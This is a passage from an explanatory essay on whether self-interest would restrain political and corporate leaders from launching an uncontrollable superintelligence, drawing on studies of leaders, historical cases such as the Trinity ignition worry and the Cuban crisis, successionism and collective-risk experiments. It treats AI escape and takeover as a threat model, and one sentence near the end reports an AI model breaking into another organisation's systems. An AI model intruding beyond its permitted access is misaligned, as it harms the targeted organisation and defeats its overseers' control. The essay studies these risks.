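The political scientists Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. They estimated how likely leaders with different backgrounds were to start a militarized dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They controlled for the country's power, its recent disputes, the leader's age and other factors.

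| Leader's background | Chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel with military service but no combat | 24% |

Leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were 55 percent more likely to start a dispute than leaders who had never served. Horowitz and Stam think such people learn to regard force as a normal tool without learning how much harm it does. Horowitz made the same point when discussing *Why Leaders Fight*, the 2015 book the two wrote with Cali Ellis. He said in the University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores 'Why Leaders Fight'* that these leaders had a positive experience of the military "without facing the risk of death".

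Former rebels were 58 percent more likely than other leaders to start a dispute, and they matter more for the self-interest argument because they had already risked their own lives. Most rebellions fail, and the losers often die or go to prison. Rebels who came to power had accepted those odds and happened to win, which may also have taught them that such odds are worth taking. In most decades, between 20 and 30 percent of the world's leaders were former rebels, although this includes people like Charles de Gaulle, who resisted a foreign occupation.

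Countries in dangerous regions might choose soldiers as leaders and then get into disputes anyway. To allow for this, Horowitz and Stam looked separately at leaders who took over after their predecessor died of natural causes in office. Leaders with military service but no combat experience were still more likely to start disputes. But in this group there were signs that combat veterans were more aggressive too, and in countries with no recent disputes the two kinds of veteran hardly differed. The evidence that combat teaches caution is therefore weaker than the table suggests. The result for rebels nearly disappears in this group, but few rebels come to power this way.

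Rulers who start wars rarely expect to die in them. Most of the disputes in these data fell well short of war, and soldiers took the physical risk. A president willing to risk soldiers' lives might still be very careful about an AI that could kill the president too.

### Older leaders

Binder's rule implies that an old leader should gamble sooner than a young one, but studies disagree on whether older leaders do. Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were more likely to start disputes and to escalate them. The pattern was reversed under personalist dictators, who face no party or army strong enough to restrain them. In the 2012 data, the link with age is weak. Twenty extra years raise the odds of starting a dispute by about 25 percent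 and have no detectable effect on wars.

Voters who expect trouble may prefer an experienced leader, which would make older leaders look more warlike than they are. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, avoided this bias by studying very close elections between candidates of very different ages, where the result was almost a matter of luck. When the older candidate narrowly won, the country was much less likely to engage in military conflict. This is better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of all leaders, though it covers only democracies. Soojin Yim (2013) found a similar pattern in companies, estimating that a firm whose chief executive is 20 years older is about 30 percent less likely to announce a takeover.

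Aggression and ambition seem to fade with age, which would make an old leader safer than the arithmetic implies. But none of these studies measured the desire to live longer, which conquest and acquisitions can't satisfy. A 75-year-old who has lost interest in both might still want the medicine that superintelligence could provide.

### Rulers who expect to stay

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1993 why a selfish ruler might look after a country. A roving bandit takes everything, because anything left behind will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and expects to keep the territory does better by taxing people moderately and protecting them, since they will then produce more to tax.

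Whether a ruler gains more by seizing property or by taxing it depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose an estate is worth 100 if the ruler seizes it and yields 5 a year in tax. A ruler with a 2 percent yearly chance of losing power can expect about 50 years of tax, worth 250, and will leave the estate alone. If the chance is 10 percent, the ruler can expect only 10 years of tax, worth 50, and will seize it. In 1996 Olson and three colleagues found that property and contract rights were more secure under autocrats who had held power for longer, although those autocrats may also have lasted longer because they governed well.

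Olson's reasoning suggests that a secure autocrat would be careful with AI, but it only partly applies. In his account, an insecure ruler can loot the country and leave the damage to a successor. Losing office would not protect a ruler from an AI disaster, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten former rulers too. If leaders mainly want to live, their incentive to be careful therefore depends on how long they expect to live rather than how long they expect to rule.

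Short tenure may do more damage to the slow work before a launch. Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan found in 1991 that chief executives spent less on research in their last years in office, though the drop was smaller among those who owned a lot of company stock. Safety research also costs money now and brings benefits later, so a departing executive might neglect it without choosing to take more risk.

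A long future in office can also encourage bad behaviour. In *Old and Young Politicians*, Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano found that younger Italian mayors who could stand again were more likely than older ones to adjust their budgets to the electoral calendar, probably because they had longer careers to protect. An AI leader with decades ahead might protect the world, as Olson would expect, or might rush out a product to protect their career.

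Leaders in danger of losing everything may gamble to survive, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection. George Downs and David Rocke modelled it in 1994. Suppose a ruler who is losing a war has a 20 percent chance of surviving a poor peace, because it would probably lead to a fatal coup, and a 30 percent chance of winning the war and surviving, with certain death in defeat. A purely selfish ruler would fight on, however many people the war kills.

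The risk of losing office does not by itself seem to make leaders take more risks. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in 2003 that leaders were less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose. In a 2011 book, they explained this by what happens to leaders after they lose power. Leaders who expect to lose an election have little to gain from a conflict and much to lose, while those who fear a coup or revolution, followed by prison or death, have little to lose by fighting. By this reasoning, the head of an AI company who might be fired has much less reason to take dangerous risks than a dictator who might be killed.

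The evidence on illness consists mostly of individual cases. Jerrold Post and Robert Robins argued in a 1993 book that sick leaders sometimes force their personal timetables on their countries. One of their examples is the last shah of Iran, who learned in the 1970s that he had cancer and kept it secret while pushing through a very rapid modernization. But the price of oil had just quadrupled, and a healthy shah might have spent the extra revenue just as quickly.

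### Who can stop the leader

A leader's bold temperament matters most when nobody can overrule the leader. In 2005, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed after autocrats died, but they detected no change after democratic leaders died. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better or worse than average changes yearly growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

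Autocracies also differ in how readily they start conflicts. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks distinguishes dictators who answer to a party or a group of officers from personalist ones who answer to nobody. Civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies, but personalist rulers were more likely to. Weeks argues that this is because no one can reliably restrain or remove them, and because the struggle that brings them to power favours people who are comfortable with force. Horowitz and Stam likewise found that leaders who were combat veterans were more aggressive in very autocratic states, but not elsewhere.

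It is hard to tell whether personalist regimes mainly select violent people or mainly remove restraints on whoever rules. If they mainly select violent people, a committee around the same ruler would help only if it could block decisions. If they mainly remove restraints, almost anyone might become dangerous as ruler. In either case, the officials around a ruler would fear for their own lives if an AI project looked likely to kill everyone. In a constrained regime, several people's self-interest could therefore stop the project, whereas in a personalist regime only the ruler's could.

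Company boards should provide a similar check, but a determined executive can weaken it. Research summarized by the Strategic Management Society (2024) found that narcissistic chief executives made board discussions of risky proposals more optimistic, and boards then put more money into those proposals. Over time, these executives also filled the board with sympathetic directors. Such a board may approve every step without exercising any judgement of its own.

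### Cruel leaders

The best-known discussion of cruel leaders and long-term risks is David Althaus and Tobias Baumann's 2020 essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. By malevolence they mean high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends), which tend to occur together. They argue that dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had these traits to an unusual degree, and that people like this could do far more harm with advanced technology. They worry most about those who are also disciplined and strategic, and propose research into tests for malevolence that such people could not easily cheat.

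Malevolent people may be somewhat more common in leadership positions. Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 corporate professionals in 2010 and found that about 4 percent, or just eight people, reached the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with 1 percent or less of the general public. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found only a weak tendency for psychopathic people to become leaders.

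Bostrom's leader is already wholly selfish, so caring less about others would not change the leader's choice. A sadist has the same reason to stay alive, and may dread losing control more than most people do because they enjoy controlling others.

Fearlessness is more of a problem for the self-interest argument. Psychologists have long believed that psychopathic people feel less fear. In a 2016 review, however, Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Berend Bulten and Inti Brazil found that psychopathic people were worse at detecting and responding to threats, but found little evidence that they felt less afraid once they noticed one. A psychopathic leader might miss a subtle sign of misalignment but react normally to an obvious one.

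Suppose a leader gives their own death only half its normal weight. In Bostrom's case where success adds 20 years to the 40 that remain, the highest acceptable risk rises from 33 to 50 percent. Where success brings 1,400 years, it rises only from 97 to about 99 percent. Having less fear of death matters most when the gain is modest, because even a leader with a normal fear of death would accept a very high risk for an enormous gain.

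Impulsive leaders might not weigh the risk at all. Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus found in 2011 that harmful impulsiveness was associated mainly with psychopathy. Narcissists tended to make quick decisions in a more useful way, and Machiavellian people were not especially impulsive. Unless they inherit the position, very impulsive people are also likely to ruin their careers before they run a government or an AI company.

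In a 2012 study, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues used personality ratings of 42 American presidents by historians and biographers. Boldness and social confidence, labelled "fearless dominance" in the study, were associated with higher ratings for leadership and crisis management. Impulsive, antisocial traits were associated with attempts at impeachment and tolerance of unethical conduct. The raters knew how each presidency had turned out, which may have influenced their personality ratings. But the results fit the evidence on executives who fly planes, whose boldness did not amount to poor judgement.

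Spite would undermine the self-interest argument even for a leader with normal fear and self-control. A malicious leader facing defeat might prefer a disaster to a rival's success, which is the one attitude that Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model. Personality tests can detect spitefulness in ordinary people, but they can't show whether someone would die to satisfy it.

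## Case histories of leaders who risked or accepted their own destruction

Historians have studied a few leaders who came close to accepting their own death, for a cause or out of spite. These cases are a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember reckless rulers than ones who quietly backed away. Leaders also say bloodthirsty things they don't mean, often to frighten an enemy, so their actions are better evidence than their words, especially when they had the power to cause a disaster themselves.

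### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer met in Berkeley to work out how nuclear weapons might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off more, the reaction could burn the whole atmosphere. This is the closest precedent for misaligned AI, because the disaster would have killed the bomb's makers along with everyone else.

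*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, at Compton's holiday home. Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Even so, the two men let the project continue while others tried to estimate the risk, according to Nautilus. Hans Bethe, who became the project's chief theorist, soon found that ignition was incredibly unlikely, as he told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

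Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it. The gas loses energy mainly because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the transparent air. Where the three were unsure of a number, they chose one that made a fire more likely, assuming for example that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. By the report's figures, heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of some 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas about one kilogram fissioned in the first test.

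Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not strictly have called ignition impossible at the time of the test. The 1946 report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Researchers at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the early 1950s, without being told why, and found that fusion was even less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

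The best-known number in this story, and the least reliable, comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and probably a slip. Bethe rejected both the number and the idea behind it, writing that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also said that Compton had never seen his calculations. The 1946 report gives no probability, so Buck or Compton may have added one later.

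If Compton did hold that threshold, he was very cautious. In Binder's model, a selfish leader in their seventies would accept a 23 percent risk, more than 75,000 times as high.

A handful of scientists and officers decided to go ahead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, knew of the question. He recalled being annoyed when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets before the test on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that anyone had told the civilian leadership about this possibility. He saw the test as a gamble by intelligent and rational men in the name of national security (Norris, 2018, *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age*). Bethe would have replied that there was no gamble. But when James Conant, the Harvard president who helped oversee the project, watched the explosion,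 the flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but thinks they checked it in poor conditions. Secrecy prevented external review, and everyone involved wanted the bomb to go ahead. Ord points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, where Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the intended fuel did, and the bomb was three times as powerful as predicted.

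A reassuring calculation can therefore still leave a risk, because it may be wrong. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance of a serious error in the argument about nitrogen, and a one in a thousand chance of ignition if there was. The total risk would have been ten in a million, about three times Compton's supposed limit. The comparison with Castle Bravo is a little unfair, since the margin at the first test was so large that a threefold error in the yield would have made no difference. Only an overlooked reaction could have mattered, but the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked a reaction in 1954.

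Self-interest seems to have worked here, since the fear of dying together made busy people stop and check. But the result was favourable, so nobody had to choose between their own survival and the bomb. The physicists could also compare energy gained with energy lost, while AI developers have no similar way to calculate whether a superintelligence will obey.

### Hitler in 1942 and in 1945

Germany's leaders apparently heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star. In the longer passage Ord quotes, Hitler also joked that scientists might one day set the globe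 on fire, but said he would certainly not live to see it.

The first remark is what we would expect from an unscrupulous ruler if the self-interest argument is right. But Speer is a poor witness. He published the story in 1969, more than 25 years after the event, and historians have since shown that he lied about a great deal, including what he knew about the murder of Europe's Jews, though he had no obvious reason to invent this exchange. Even if the story is true, Hitler's unease had little to do with what Germany did. According to Inside Science, the country had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942 for practical reasons. The second remark is less comforting, because a ruler who expects a disaster to come after his death has no selfish reason to prevent it.

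On 19 March 1945, with Allied armies inside Germany, Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, industry, communications and supplies that the enemy might use. Speer is again the main witness to Hitler's reasons, but this time his account dates from the period. In a letter to Hitler ten days later, Speer recalled him saying that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too, and that there was no need to preserve what Germans would require for even the most primitive existence.

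Hitler had the authority to order the demolition but was losing the power to enforce the order. Speer, army commanders, local officials and factory owners obstructed it, and much of the demolition never happened. Hitler killed himself six weeks after giving the order.

Hitler's attitude to his own survival need not have changed between 1942 and 1945, since by 1945 he had almost nothing left to protect. Under Binder's rule, a ruler who expects to live another six weeks would accept a risk of about 99 percent for a chance of rescue. But the demolition order offered no such chance. If Speer reported him accurately, Hitler was content for his own people to die after him, which looks more like spite than self-interest. A superintelligence project under such a ruler in the last weeks of a lost war would be extremely dangerous, and the obstruction that saved Germany's bridges might not work if he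 could launch the system himself.

### Expecting to outlive the catastrophe

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the usual example of a group that wanted to end the world. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was coming and that killing people could benefit them spiritually. He had about 10,000 followers in Japan, including trained chemists, and almost complete authority over them. Their attempts to make biological weapons failed, partly because they sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, but they did make the nerve gas sarin. Their sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

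Asahara acted on his beliefs to the limit of his technical ability, but he didn't act like someone who wanted to die. He taught that his followers would survive the war and rebuild the world. The men who released the gas in Tokyo carried an antidote, and the attack was immediately meant to disrupt an expected police raid. Two months later, the police found Asahara hiding in a small hidden compartment in one of the group's buildings. He is a better example of a leader who thinks disaster will spare the chosen few than of one who accepts his own destruction. Jim Jones, who like Hitler believed that his enemies were closing in, went further in 1978, when he led more than 900 followers to their deaths in Guyana and died with them.

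Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow in November 1957 that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half. If half died, he said, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and the population would eventually return to 2.7 billion.

When Mao spoke calmly in 1957 about losing half of humanity in a nuclear war, he had no nuclear weapons. He had a reason to sound unafraid of those who did, because a country that appears indifferent to a threat is harder to blackmail. China tested its first bomb in 1964, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and built an arsenal that was small by superpower standards. In October 1969, when Chinese leaders feared a Soviet nuclear strike, Mao left Beijing for Wuhan for his own safety.

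Mao's remark also assumed that half of humanity would survive, presumably including many Chinese communists. Neither his words nor Asahara's conduct shows a willingness to cause a disaster with no survivors. Both men resemble the leader who accepts more risk because he expects to survive a disaster.

### Castro, Khrushchev and Kennedy

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 26 October, Fidel Castro wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that an American attack was almost imminent. If the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he argued, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever", however harsh the solution (JFK Library translation).

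Khrushchev understood this as a proposal to strike first with nuclear weapons, and said so in a letter four days later. Castro answered that he had meant a response to an invasion already under way. But he also wrote that Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them and had not asked for the missiles to be withdrawn. dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* quotes a book that says he "could not conceive of any retreat". Of all these leaders, Castro came closest to accepting his own death for a cause while he still had a country to lose. In 2010, aged 84, he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that it hadn't been worth it.

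Castro could not have launched the missiles, because Soviet officers controlled them. But he did control Cuba's own anti-aircraft guns, and he ordered their crews to fire on low-flying American planes. On 28 October, Khrushchev (1962) asked him to stop giving the Pentagon excuses, writing, "Do not let yourselves be provoked." Castro (1962) defended the gunfire the same day in *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev*, arguing that earlier flights had posed no real danger but the latest ones did. So he took a real risk with the weapons he had, which makes it harder to dismiss his letter as talk.

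Both men who could have started a nuclear war backed down. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba. John F. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. When a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane on 27 October and killed its pilot, Kennedy did not order the retaliation his military advisers wanted.

Khrushchev was as much a communist as Castro, so ideology alone doesn't explain the difference between them. According to a Wilson Center summary of his letter to Castro, he later defended the withdrawal by stressing that communism could advance by peaceful means. His colleagues removed him from office in 1964, with Cuba among their complaints. He lived as a pensioner until 1971, which was clearly a better outcome for him than a nuclear war.

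The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that fear restrains leaders, but they became afraid enough to hold back only after taking an enormous risk. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled him saying that the odds of war were between one in three and even. Kennedy may have been speaking loosely, and a war need not have become nuclear. Still, if he meant roughly that, an apparently sane president with a young family knowingly accepted odds well above the 23 percent limit in Binder's model. Both sides also understood less than they thought. According to Unredacted's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010), Kennedy's defence secretary told him that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians in Cuba, when there were about 43,000 armed Soviet troops, some of them with nuclear cruise missiles within fifteen miles of the American base at Guantanamo.

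### "Better dead than Red"

The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. In their 2025 paper on superintelligence strategy, safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative is falling behind a rival, a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare several powers reasoning this way to a global game of Russian roulette, and they regard it as a danger to be prevented.

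Officials can reach such a figure without being fanatics. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a rival will build superintelligence and dominate the world if their own country holds back. Suppose they also consider domination half as bad as an AI disaster, and see no benefit in winning except avoiding domination. They should accept a risk of up to 20 percent. An official who believes that domination is as bad as extinction should accept up to 40 percent. If three countries each build a system with a 15 percent risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39 percent.

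Rendall and colleagues also use the Cuban crisis to argue that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. Kennedy's reported odds support them, but AI carries a different kind of risk. Kennedy could raise the pressure, see how Khrushchev responded and step back. A government can also abandon an AI project before it is finished, but once a superintelligence is out of control, nobody can withdraw it as Khrushchev withdrew his missiles. Leaders used to managing crises may not notice this difference.

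Not everyone in that generation agreed with the slogan. Compton, who was working against Nazi Germany, said he would choose slavery over even a small chance of extinction.

People who sincerely mean "Better dead than Red" are not being selfish. A purely selfish official might face nothing worse than early retirement if a rival won. A patriot who would die to keep the country free could accept a far higher risk of destruction, and would feel noble about it. A devoted leader may therefore be more dangerous here than a selfish one, even though the self-interest argument treats the selfish leader as the hardest case.

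### Leaders who would not mind being replaced

All the leaders discussed so far would have considered an AI takeover a defeat, but successionists think AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or even good.

The best-known successionist scientist is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, the method of training AI through rewards. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to embrace and prepare for the handover to AI. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it is inevitable because no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He added that people can choose to see these AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them,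 or to be horrified.

Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable doesn't show that it is good, and a person could accept every step of the argument and still try to delay succession. Sutton doesn't head any of the leading AI companies, so his influence comes mainly through his research and students.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has had far more power. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that he heard Page argue with Elon Musk at a party in California. Tegmark says Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, expected a good outcome if people let digital minds be free, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans. Musk has told much the same story, but he is not a neutral witness, since he presents the quarrel as one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI as a rival to Google. Tegmark's account is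 stronger, but Page doesn't seem to have given his own version in public.

While Page still ran Google's parent company, Alphabet, researchers at its DeepMind laboratory helped write a 2016 paper on how to stop AI systems from learning to resist interruption. Whatever he believed about digital life, he didn't prevent his company from studying how to control it, though that doesn't prove he supported the work. He stepped down as chief executive in 2019, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin still hold special shares that together give them a majority of the votes.

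Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement to advance AI as fast as possible. Its founders, among them the physicist Guillaume Verdon, declared in 2022 that it had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Many people who adopted the label seem to want only faster growth and less regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen listed Verdon's pseudonym among the patron saints of his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, but the manifesto presents AI as a way to make humans more capable.

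Nobody appears to have surveyed presidents or chief executives about successionism, so estimates of how common it is among people with the power to act on it are mostly guesswork. The evidence is anecdotal. In 2025, for example, the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes. Heads of government tend to say the opposite of what Sutton says, as Xi did when he called for AI to remain under human control. Successionism is probably rare among rulers and somewhat less rare in Silicon Valley, but it could still matter because one successionist among the leading actors might be enough.

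A successionist leader may welcome AI inheriting the earth in 200 years and still be very unhappy to die next year. How much successionism changes their choice depends on how highly they value being replaced by AI. In Bostrom's case of a leader with 40 years left who would gain 20 more from success, the highest acceptable risk is 33 percent if the leader considers a disaster worth nothing. If they consider being replaced by AI as good as 20 more years of life, the limit rises to 50 percent. If they consider it as good as 40 more years, they would launch at any risk short of certainty.

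Most successionists would probably not value just any replacement that highly. Page reportedly expected free digital minds to turn out well, and Sutton compares them to children. A superintelligence that killed everyone to pursue some pointless goal would disappoint both, so even successionists have some reason to worry about misaligned AI. But successionists have much less reason to insist on an off switch, and they might not discover what kind of successor they had built until it could act without their approval.

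## Experiments and war games in which players risk shared ruin

Experimenters can study how people respond to a shared danger by giving a group modest sums of money and warning that everyone may lose it unless enough members pay to prevent a disaster. They can then change one feature of the danger at a time, such as the odds of disaster or whether players know exactly what would trigger it, which nobody can do with a historical case like the Cuban missile crisis. War games about AI are more realistic, but they allow much less exact comparisons.

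### Paying to prevent a shared loss

The standard game comes from a 2008 experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all of it, depending on the version of the game.

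| Risk of loss if the group falls short | Each player keeps if all pay a fair share | Each player can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The top row counts against the self-interest argument, because half the groups failed even though success would have left each member with five times as much as doing nothing. The players couldn't talk to one another, so anyone who expected the others to hold back had a reason to hold back too. The lower two rows don't count against the argument, because players who cared only about their own money had no reason to prevent those disasters.

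Communication between players helps, but it doesn't change everyone's behavior. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an earlier experiment in which letting players make non-binding pledges greatly raised the chance of success. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped cooperative players keep paying when their group fell behind, while genuine free riders, whom a purely selfish AI leader resembles, ignored it.

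Having more to lose doesn't seem to make people more careful either. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 percent game with starting sums from €20 to €60, and poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than richer ones. This is some evidence against the idea that autocrats will be careful because they have so much to lose. However, a rich player could hope that others would make up the shortfall, whereas a ruler with the most advanced AI project can't leave its safety to anyone else.

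### A known danger point and a hidden one

In Milinski's game, everyone knew how much the group had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this amount. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Players could announce targets and pledges beforehand, but didn't have to keep them.

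When the players knew that they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups bought enough. In each of the other two, a single player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the players knew only that the danger point lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, all ten groups failed. They bought 77 chips on average, down from 151, and only one group bought enough to have any chance of escape, a 7 percent chance.

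A selfish player's incentives explain the collapse. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 150, a player who withdraws one saves €1 and loses a little over €15. If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the 5-cent payment, but the chip costs €1. Selfish players therefore have no reason to buy more chips, even though the group should keep buying because each chip gains the ten players €2 in total.

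By this reasoning, cooperation should survive slight uncertainty but fail abruptly once the range exceeds about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found almost exactly this pattern.

| Chips needed | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
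| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None |

AI developers are in a similar position. If they all knew that any system above a certain level of ability would escape control, each would have a strong selfish reason to stop below it. Nobody knows where that level is, so each new system may seem to add only a little danger, while its developer collects the profit. Research into where that level is could help a great deal, but only if it gave a precise answer. More research into how bad a loss of control would be might not help much, since uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the experiment.

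In one respect, shared ruin may be harder to avoid with AI than in the chip game. A generous player can make up for a selfish one by buying extra chips, but a careful company can't make up for another company's uncontrolled superintelligence.

In the 2012 experiment, what players knew about the danger point mattered far more than how bold they were. Most of the students were averse to risk, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that this had no discernible influence on what they did. The students were probably much more alike than presidents and founders are, so the result doesn't show that a leader's temperament is unimportant.

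### Warnings that arrive halfway through

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning partway through a game makes people more careful, as Shah hoped early AI failures would. They had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game like Milinski's. Players started with $40 each, and if their group paid too little, they lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Groups that knew they needed $120 had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 percent for groups that knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240.

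The collapse was much milder than in the chip game, perhaps partly because players could watch one another over several rounds. The range also started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first hundred chips in the 100-to-200 game did not.

Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range for the target. A vague warning of $84 to $156 made no difference, and those groups had a 38 percent chance of escape. Groups given a more precise range of $108 to $132 had a 61 percent chance, although with ten groups in each condition this improvement could have been luck.

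The precise warning made groups more careful, but only two of the ten that received it paid the $132, or $22 per player, needed to remove all risk. The average was $124, almost exactly what the researchers' model predicts for selfish players. On average, the ten groups were left with a 39 percent chance of disaster, which about $1.30 more from each player would have eliminated.

An AI accident may resemble the vague warning more than the precise one. When one of Anthropic's models broke into another organisation's systems, the company learned that its safeguards could fail, but not how capable a model would have to be before nobody could stop it.

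### Safety in public, speed in private

In *Intelligence Rising*, which a group of academics began developing in 2019, players take the roles of government leaders and technology executives who compete to build advanced AI. They spend limited resources on making AI more capable or safer, and dice rolls decide some outcomes. Misalignment depends partly on the players' choices, because those who neglect safety face worse odds when they deploy a powerful system.

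In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. The companies usually ended up in a race, with "firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally", according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Players reached international agreements but often struggled to make them hold. These are facilitators' impressions, not a count of outcomes, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

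The gap between what companies said and did also appeared among the German students. When they knew the danger point, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, 82 percent bought fewer. They were then using pledges to get other people to pay. The students had no shareholders or governments to please, so a hidden danger point and a private cost seem enough to produce this behaviour.

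### Officials in a simulated crisis

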